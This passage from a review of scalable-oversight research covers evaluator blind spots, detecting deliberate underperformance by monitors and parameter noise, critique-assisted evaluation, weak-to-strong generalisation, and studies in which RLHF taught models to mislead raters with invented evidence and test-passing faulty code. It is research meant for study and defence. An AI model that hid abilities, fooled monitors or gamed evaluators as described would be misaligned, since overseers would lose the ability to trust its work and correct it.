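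A sharper evaluator helps only in some cases. Suppose it can tell Y from Z, and the first agent returns Y in response to Z. The evaluator can then detect that the reply is wrong, but an honest agent that confuses the two programs could have made the same mistake. If the imitation is perfect, no evaluator that looks only at behaviour can tell whether an agent is hiding an ability or lacks it. An imperfect imitator may be detectable, because it has to predict how a weaker agent would reply and may predict wrongly. Mahran's theorem establishes that a suitable set of replies exists, but not that a real agent could work them out.

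The regress returns here because the evaluator has a partition too. It has the same impression of Y and Z, so it cannot discover on its own that they differ. Another evaluator that can tell them apart has to point this out, and that evaluator will have its own blind spots. Mahran writes that the regress "has no privileged end point", whether the evaluators are people or language models.

### Absent abilities and visible quality

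The bound applies to claims that an agent lacks an ability, such as a developer's argument that a model is safe because it cannot recognise or plant a backdoor. Mahran argues that behavioural tests support such a claim only if one assumes that the model was cooperating.

An evaluator can still judge the quality of a particular piece of work without knowing the limits of the agent's ability. The evaluator in the example can tell that W is better than the other three programs and reward an agent for writing it, whatever else that agent can notice. A mathematician can likewise confirm that a proof is valid without knowing what else its writer could prove. The evaluator's blind spot does affect its judgments of quality when it can't tell good work from bad. If the backdoored program looked just like W, the evaluator would give both the same reward, which would do nothing to discourage backdoors.

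The ability to tell things apart also doesn't guarantee competence. A program that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly, because it returns a different output for each input, but it understands none of them. An evaluator might notice every difference between two research papers and still choose the worse one. A builder therefore needs evidence both that an evaluator can see the relevant differences and that it judges well.

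None of this is an argument against giving people AI assistance. In Mahran's theory, a test can certify more only if the evaluator becomes sharper, and evaluation assistance can make a person a sharper evaluator if the assistant detects differences that the person misses.

### Evaluators with different blind spots

A group of evaluators can tell a set of programs apart even if no member can do so alone. Suppose a second evaluator confuses W and X but can tell Y from Z, so that its partition is {W, X}, {Y}, {Z}. The first evaluator can tell W from X, so together they can distinguish all four programs. An extra evaluator improves the group's ability to distinguish programs exactly when it separates at least one pair that all the others confuse, so running the same evaluator again with the same partition doesn't help.

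This result is the most useful one for a builder, who can look for evaluators that miss different things instead of one evaluator that nobody needs to check. It does not end the regress, because all the evaluators may share a blind spot that none can detect. The builder also still needs a way to decide what to do when they disagree. How much protection a builder gets from adding AI evaluators depends heavily on whether they make sufficiently different mistakes, which is an empirical question.

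Mahran applies the same idea to different sources of information about one model. Suppose a model fully controls what its written reasoning shows, but an evaluator also reads a system log that the model cannot alter. If the evaluator checks that the two sources agree, the model can hide only what the log does not record. A longer explanation from the model adds no independent source, because the model writes that too.

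An experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), which Mahran discusses, gives some idea of how well consistency checks work when the model writes both sources. The researchers told models to underperform deliberately, and a monitor looked for answers that did not fit the models' reasoning. When models succeeded in underperforming, the monitor approved 2–6% of attempts if the models did not know about it and 16–36% if they did, so it still caught most attempts by models that knew. Most models were also less successful at underperforming when they tried to hide it. Mahran suggests that this is because the reasoning and the answer come from the same computation, so a change to one can disturb the other.

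Researchers can also get around the limits of behavioural testing by altering the model. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability without the password. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the parameters of models instructed to underperform, and scores improved significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the model was underperforming. Mahran's bound does not rule out either method because it concerns tests of an unchanged model. But the researchers had made the models underperform themselves, and Mahran expects noise to have a weaker effect on tasks that need more processing, where it may destroy the ability before it disrupts the concealment.

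### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky is a prominent early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI. Irving is one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, and had worked at several AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute before becoming chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. They began by taking turns to state beliefs they thought the other might reject, and held a hand low or high to show how much they disagreed.

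Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so it does not depend on a theorem about programs. A method of oversight could be sound in theory and still fail because the company using it skips a check, stops training too early or releases a model under commercial pressure. Neither the supervisory tower nor the partition theory covers such failures, and a better proof would not prevent them. This form of scepticism may be the more serious one for a builder, and it is harder to test in advance because it depends on how organisations will behave with systems that do not exist yet.

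Irving's own research supports a more hopeful view of the technical problem, since his work on prover-estimator debate shows that a suitable game can, in theory, stop obfuscated arguments from earning rewards for wrong answers. But when an interviewer from 80,000 Hours asked when it would be right to slow down AI development, he replied "Now", and added that the right moment had probably already passed. He thought it would be hard for one developer to slow down alone, but that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed.

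Irving is also cautious about the experimental evidence. In an online comment on obfuscated arguments, he wrote that scalable oversight experiments since the original work on the problem had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect it. He hoped for more debate experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to probe such arguments. Until researchers run those tests, earlier experiments that did not find the problem are weak evidence that a hierarchy would avoid it.

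## Whether assistance makes evaluation easier at every level

No hierarchy is guaranteed to work, so a builder needs evidence that assistance improves people's judgement and continues to do so when they need help to judge the assistant. This involves three claims, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

- Judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.
- Judging work with a critic's help is easier than judging it alone.
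- Judging a critique is easier than writing one.

If people judge better with a critic's help than alone, they can use that help to train one agent whose work they could not have judged unaided. Adding further levels also depends on critiques being easier to judge than to write.

### Judging compared with producing

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, compared writing summaries with judging them. They trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise fiction. Labellers either wrote a summary of a passage or chose the better of two that a model had written, and choosing was three times as fast. Once the researchers had 10,000 to 20,000 written summaries, more comparisons also improved the model far more than more written summaries did. This supports the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it, although a choice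 between two summaries conveys much less information than a finished summary.

Judging can still be slow and unreliable. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, though the programs were usually short, and still missed many bugs that language models caught.

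In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike raises a harder case, in which reviewers cannot run a program because it might break out of its test environment. Rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Whether work is easier to judge than to produce therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator can test it safely.

### Judging a book by its summaries

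Wu and colleagues also built an early version of a hierarchy. A fixed rule cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries until one summary covered the whole book. Books of several hundred thousand words needed three rounds of summarising. In recursive reward modelling's numbering, A(1) summarises passages and A(2) summarises A(1)'s summaries, although one model did both jobs in this case.

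The labellers who judged A(2)'s work saw only the summaries A(2) had been given, not the book. Reading the book would have made each judgement of a whole-book summary more than 50 times as expensive.

For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They were also rated much lower than the model's work on any individual step.

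We would expect this if labellers approve summaries that are faithful to what they can see but wrong about the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that she is being asked to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller judging the summary one level up would have had no reason to object to the error.

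Feedback from the higher levels did not help much either, even though assistance made whole-book summaries much less work to judge. A model trained only on the first group of passages, usually 10 to 13 of them, and the single summary above them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected several causes, including accumulated errors and an improvised training schedule.

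### Critics that help people find flaws

With a critic, the person still sees the original work, and the critic points out what is wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to critique summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers listed as many flaws in the summaries as they could find. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click.

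Labellers with help listed about 50% more flaws. This encouraged Leike, but it is weak evidence on its own, because the labellers may have accepted false critiques along with true ones. To check, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. The writers then judged whether labellers had found that flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

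| Result on the misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The gain of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its sampling error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The critiques were about as accurate as before, which suggests that labellers were not accepting everything the model wrote. But even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

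Help also made the labellers stricter. With critiques, they found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The critiques did not save time, and Saunders and colleagues warn that positive results might not carry over to work that is really difficult to judge.

McAleese and colleagues studied a more realistic task, reviewing code from ChatGPT's training data. Like Saunders and colleagues, they used planted errors. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's programs and described each one as though they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model for a new critic, CriticGPT.

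CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. For programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also an imaginary one. The researchers could shift this balance by changing the bonus for length when choosing among 28 candidate critiques. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

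Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more comprehensive but contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they helped mainly by removing false criticisms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, other reviewers who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may come from the critic picking out the more doubtful answers, rather than from people judging any given answer better, though both effects would be useful to someone building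 a hierarchy of evaluators.

Neither team used the improved judgements to train the agent under review. Kenton and colleagues later did this with an AI judge in their 2026 debate experiment. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better programs, but they warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. They called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and did not know when a further level would be appropriate, or whether critique could support one.

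### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help only with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways.

- To measure detection, they asked the model how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and kept the answer with the lower probability.
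- To measure critique, they had the model criticise each answer. A person judged how serious the stated flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious one.

They then compared the quality of the answers each method selected. If detection selects better answers, there is a discriminator-critique gap, meaning that the model can detect the worse answer but its critiques do not enable a person to identify it. The gap was positive for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, and negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. As models became more capable, the gap for summaries stayed about the same size.

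A positive gap does not prove that a model is withholding anything. In the summary task, for example, a model might recognise a careless writer's style and predict a flaw without being able to identify it. The comparison may also understate the problem, because a person screened the critiques, but not the probabilities, for validity. The models learned to write critiques by imitating people, so reinforcement learning could widen or narrow the gap.

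Leike called the gap between the flaws a model notices and those it states "surprisingly small". His team later struggled to find a clean example of it in simple tasks or in a set of programs they had built for this purpose, which he took as a good sign. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models. If this persists, a more capable assistant will notice more flaws but leave as much unsaid as before, and what it leaves unsaid cannot affect the reward.

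### When help makes judges worse

Critics can also talk people out of correct judgements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from an AI system's answers. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

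They then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The only one that significantly improved accuracy was showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% they scored unaided.

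Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised their accuracy more when the AI was right, to 86%, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a form of one-round debate, avoided this over-reliance but also did not help when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the arguments.

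The combined system reached 91.3% when raters saw evidence from the AI. However, the assisted raters took part later than the unaided ones, and some had probably had practice. The system reached 90.3% with unaided raters in a later round, so experience may explain some of the gain. By then, individual raters had improved to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. Help that works for new raters may therefore stop working as they gain experience.

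Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for similar benefits on a much wider range of questions. They drew 1,886 items from nine collections, covering expert knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. More than 420 people took part, and the AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They excluded one collection that was too easy for the AI. On the rest, the AI scored 68.9% and a majority vote of people scored 49.9%. Combining the human and AI answers according to their confidence gave 69.3%. People added little because they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were.

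The researchers then gave people two kinds of help with the items on which the AI was least confident. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7% on those items. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items it got wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from adopting the AI's correct answers rather than correcting its mistakes.

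The other kind of help split a question into parts, and people answered the parts the AI was unsure about. This added 25 points on questions about long stories and articles, but nothing on any of the three deception tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. The breakdown left out what people most needed to judge. Leike and colleagues had asked for exhaustive breakdowns because of this danger.

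*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) examines individual cases in which assistance had an especially large effect. In one, the sub-questions looked like careful reasoning, but each repeated the model's existing preference. The only sub-question that could have counted against that preference got the answer "yes", and the final synthesis did not account for it. In another, the model's overall verdict was correct, but people saw only its sub-questions. The model had answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest blank, which gave people more ways to reach a wrong answer. These cases are among the most extreme, so they show how assistance can mislead, but not how often it does.

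The same study suggests that labels can make raters look over-reliant when they are not. Raters seemed to have trusted the model too much when it called one AI agent's behaviour suspicious. A closer reading showed that the agent had sent data out, as the model said. The "correct" label apparently recorded whether the agent had succeeded in its hidden task, not whether it had acted suspiciously.

### Judging critiques of critiques

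To train a critic, people have to judge its critiques. Saunders and colleagues found little sign that this is easier than judging the original work. Two labellers who compared critiques agreed about 75% of the time, the same as when they compared summaries. McAleese and colleagues found that labellers agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. DeepSeek's mathematicians found that checking a reported flaw can be easier than searching for one, but reliable rankings of critiques seemed to depend on knowing at least one flaw in advance.

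In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the higher levels directly. They recruited 32 graduates and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. The sets covered mathematics, Chinese reading, English reading, visual puzzles and the reasoning part of the civil service test. The experiment had up to four stages.

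1. People answered a question and explained their reasoning.
2. In a first-order critique, another person read two such answers, assessed them and gave an answer of their own.
3. In a second-order critique, someone read the two answers and two critiques of them, then did the same.
4. In a third-order critique, someone also read two second-order critiques before answering.

If AI agents did the first three stages, A(3) would produce the answers, A(2) the critiques and A(1) the second-order critiques. The person would do the fourth stage.

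Each additional order of critique takes more work. A third-order critique requires two answers, two critiques and two second-order critiques before the final judgement, making seven judgements in all. Wen and colleagues therefore compared third-order critique with a majority vote at a lower stage that used the same effort. They tested the third order on two of the question sets, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

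| Final stage | Mathematics, single judgement | Mathematics, vote at equal effort | English, single judgement | English, vote at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| First-order critique | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Second-order critique | 90.6% | 91.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Third-order critique | 93.8% | 93.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

In the single-judgement columns, accuracy in mathematics rises by 27.5 percentage points from the first stage to the last. Extra effort alone produces about 70% of that rise, because seven people who answer independently and vote reach 85.9%. If they put the same effort into second-order critiques and vote, they reach 91.2%. Compared with second-order critiques and voting, a third order of critique adds only 2.6 points in mathematics and 4.2 in English.

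The third-order critics scored higher than a simple vote of all the earlier answers, which gave 87.5% in mathematics and 60.2% in English, so they did more than count the opinions they had read. Critics were also more confident at higher orders in English, and slightly more so in mathematics. Higher-order judgements were faster only in English, where the time fell from about 18 minutes to 14, while mathematics took roughly 14 to 15 minutes at every stage.

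With only 64 questions, some of these differences are too small to interpret. If a proportion p of answers is correct, its standard error is approximately

√(p × (1 − p) / 64)

The standard error is 3.6 percentage points for the second-order result in mathematics and 3.0 for the third-order result. If the samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 3.1 points, or two questions. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both stages used the same questions. But even if the third-order critics had corrected two errors and introduced none, this would happen by chance one time in four if each change were equally likely to be a correction or a new error. With independent samples, an experiment would need about 1,150 questions at each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

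The evidence is stronger for the lower orders, because accuracy rose in all five subjects, by an average of 11 points from answers to first-order critiques and another 5 at the second order. At equal effort, however, a second-order critique was on average only 1.6 points more accurate than a vote of first-order critics, and in Chinese reading the two were equally accurate.

The experiment also does not show whether people judged the critiques well, because Wen and colleagues scored only the final answer to the original question. A third-order critic who found the right answer may have assessed every critique correctly, or may have used the extra explanations to solve the problem. This difference matters for recursive reward modelling because people have to reward the critic as well as the agent that gave the answer.

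The same 32 people then judged answers and critiques from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. The researchers chose harder mathematics questions and an English test for language students, on which people did worse than the models. The people wrote only the final critique, and the models did all the earlier stages.

| Questions and model | People unaided | First order | Second order | Third order |
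|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the models' answers helped people a great deal, as expected when the models know more. People who judged two answers were also more accurate than the answers themselves, by 1.6 to 7 points. Accuracy rose again at the second order in three of the four settings, but at the third order it fell in those three and rose only in English with the larger model. The falls amount to one to three questions, so they are weak evidence of decline, just as the gain of two questions was weak evidence of progress. Still, the steady rise in the all-human experiment did not recur when AI wrote the critiques, which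 is the case that matters for a hierarchy of AI evaluators.

Wen and colleagues had also removed every question that the models always got right or always got wrong. This made the test of critique more informative, but it left out the questions on which a model makes the same mistake every time, where its critiques are most likely to mislead.

Models did worse when they judged one another's work without a person. Across several collections of questions, critiques of every order generally brought little or no improvement over the models' original answers. On difficult questions, which the models answered correctly in fewer than 70% of attempts, first-order critiques usually helped, but higher orders added little. For example, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 25% on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its score rose to 40% with first-order critiques,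 but was 35% with second-order critiques and 37% with third-order critiques.

The models also rarely recovered when both answers were wrong. In those cases, first-order critiques by a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time, and higher-order critiques did so no more than 2% of the time. Wen and colleagues used small models and, unlike DeepSeek with its evaluators, had not trained them to write critiques, so current systems may do better.

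In *ReFeR*, Narsupalli, Chandra and colleagues (2025) arranged existing language and image models in two levels, without training them, to provide feedback and a final judgement. This was more accurate than earlier methods on four benchmarks for judging generated text and images. The comparison does not isolate the second level's contribution, because the method also benefits from using several models and extra computation. To measure that contribution, one would have to compare the method with a larger first-level vote that uses the same amount of computation.

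## What the first evaluators rest on

People training the first critic, A(1), have no AI assistant to help them check it, so they have to find its faults by themselves. Any faults they miss will affect the help that A(1) gives when they train A(2). This is the bootstrapping problem. It has three parts, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Human judgement contains errors. In an online discussion of the 2018 proposal, a reader added that people may judge well only in circumstances like those they are used to, and that a very capable agent could change those circumstances quickly. DeepMind's researchers agreed that this was an important problem but left it out of the proposal, which considers how to align a single agent with a single user.

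A reward model must also interpret people's feedback correctly. Leike and colleagues ask how an algorithm can learn to do this if it cannot already interpret some feedback. For example, people who score an agent with numbers often adjust the scores to how well it currently behaves, so they may give a clumsy agent a higher score than a skilled one for the same step in the right direction. A reward model that takes both scores at face value learns inconsistent values for the same behaviour. Leike and colleagues propose starting with well-established forms of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using what the model has learned from them to introduce richer ones.

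This part has become easier, because a pretrained language model already understands a great deal of what people tell it. Leike and colleagues anticipated that an agent might be easier to align once it had learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation for other reasons. But a builder who starts from a pretrained model takes on the third part of the problem. Nobody has verified what such a model aims at, so the regress of evaluators that worries sceptics begins at the first level. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, warns that a model used as an overseer may fail because of hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may exploit it. More than 100 researchers, AI developers and officials from 13 countries, meeting in Singapore in May 2026, listed among the core research gaps that "the alignment of overseer AIs is itself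 unverified". They added that the rapidly growing use of AI inside AI companies, including for safety oversight, makes this gap more serious.

### Tasks that people can judge alone

The 2018 proposal starts from tasks so narrow that people can judge them without help. The simulated backflips showed that ordinary reward modelling can work when a good result is easy to recognise. But training changes the work people have to judge, and an agent rewarded for approval may learn to produce mistakes that people do not notice.

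In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect under ordinary training conditions, without asking or encouraging the models to deceive anyone. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Another model wrote programs, which raters had ten minutes to test and accept or reject. The raters, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, judged work from before and after reinforcement learning without being told which was which.

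The rewards imitated human approval in three ways. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's judgments on the same kind of task, and another from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

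| Source of the reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong work that raters accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on reading questions | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was barely more likely to be correct. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there cannot come from a change in which problems it failed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

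The reading model had learned to invent more plausible evidence, quote selectively and stick to one line of argument. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied more on tests, which its faulty programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but only the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote.

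The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness alone does not explain their mistakes. The problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

A detector that examines a model's internal activations did little better than chance at catching misleading work from the models in this experiment. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Detecting deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can catch deception that arises unintentionally.

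These models had only 7 billion parameters, and the raters worked under time limits and gave only yes-or-no verdicts. But the 2026 debate experiments suggest that the problem persists. The solver trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to fool an AI judge, and manipulative wording swayed the people in the study by Liu and colleagues.

People can answer these reading questions, which is uncomfortable for a builder. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had set the correct answers. Whether people can judge a task therefore depends on the task, how long they have, and what the agent has learned to do. Giving raters more time would probably help, but it may not be enough. The reward model in the first row had learned from people who worked without a time limit, and the agent still found ways to score well with wrong answers.

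### Non-experts checked against experts

If people's verdicts can be wrong without their noticing, a builder needs a way to measure how often this happens. Ajeya Cotra proposed one in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, and stop when they think they have succeeded. Experts then mark the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

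Sandwiching tests a base for the hierarchy before anyone has to rely on it. The experts' marks show whether the non-experts' confidence was justified. If it was not, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works at the first attempt, because nobody will be able to mark the result when the model knows more than every expert.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment of this kind for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions. Some came from specialist exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult. They could chat with an Anthropic language model that often made mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

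| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, a single person closed just over half of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and nearly two thirds of it on the stories. The participants devised their own ways to check the model's answers. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking for its conclusion, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Others asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. They also found that the model accepted corrections too readily,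 agreeing with their misunderstandings as well as their valid objections.

For the base of a hierarchy, the confidence figures matter more than the accuracy. On 84 exam questions, the four participants' combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were correct. If a builder trained A(1) on these answers, about one in five would be wrong but marked as almost certain.

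Bowman and colleagues are careful about what they claim. They relaxed Cotra's design by not letting participants retrain the model and by using an answer key instead of experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in a real case, although accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Each task had just five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%). This was reasonable, because someone who outperforms the model doesn't count as a non-expert, but it also makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help.

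More recent experiments that score assisted people against known answers are less encouraging. In the 2022 study, people with help beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks. In the 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, people with help only matched the AI, even on the questions that were hardest for it. The studies used different questions and gave different kinds of help, so they do not establish a trend. But people will probably add less as models become more knowledgeable, so a method that passes a sandwiching test with one model needs to be tested again with the next.

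### Drawing on what the stronger model already knows

Weak-to-strong generalisation instead allows the first evaluators to be poor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a strong pretrained model may already be able to tell good work from bad. If a model can write complicated code, it can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to bring out this ability, and flawed labels might be enough for that.

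The OpenAI team tested the idea with small models in the place of people. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model on those labels. They then measured the performance gap recovered, the same score that Anthropic later set its AI researchers to improve. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would reach 90% if it trained on correct labels. If it reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered

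(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

or half of the gap.

The students almost always outperformed their teachers. When the teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap across 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions about ethics. But on the task most relevant to a hierarchy, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%, and hardly ever more than 20% even when the teacher was not much weaker. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

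They also tried several small steps instead of one large one, which is the closest their study comes to a hierarchy. The smallest model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for a larger one still, which labelled data for the final student. This improved results considerably in chess puzzles, where students recovered much less when the gap in size was large. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with reward models. That makes sense, because intermediate steps are useful only where students recover more across a small gap, and on those tasks they recovered about as much across a large one, or more.

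#### Which mistakes the student copies

With unlimited data, plain training on the teacher's labels should produce a student that imitates its teacher perfectly and so recovers none of the performance gap. The method therefore relies on the student learning the task before it learns the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 more on reward modelling, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a real supervisor would lack.

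The students did copy some errors. Their rate of agreement with their teachers was often higher than the teachers' accuracy. If a teacher is right in 70% of cases and the student agrees with it in 80%, the student must be repeating a mistake in at least 10%. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. On the language tasks, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest teacher.

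Later theory is largely consistent with this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance that depend mainly on the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be accurate on new cases, its confidence has to match its accuracy, and the student should not train for too long. The confident errors in the sandwiching experiment suggest that people would often be overconfident teachers.

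People may also be worse teachers than small models because a strong model can copy human errors more easily, which this kind of experiment cannot show. A strong model has little experience of how a small model goes wrong, which may be why it has trouble copying those errors. But its training data is full of human writing, so it probably knows human errors very well and might predict what a rater would say as easily as it works out what is true. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and the real problem. Another is that their models had already read human work of the quality they were supposed to reach, whereas knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to bring out.

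#### Dependence on earlier training

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports the idea that weak supervision mainly draws out what a model already has. It compared two families of open models, including in runs with only eight training problems. Qwen models, whose earlier training had prepared them well for mathematics and science, generalised in those fields but failed on graph problems. Llama models failed in every field. Their rewards in mathematics rose quickly, so the training would have seemed to be working if judged by reward alone, but many of their correct answers came from memory and were not supported by the reasoning they wrote down.

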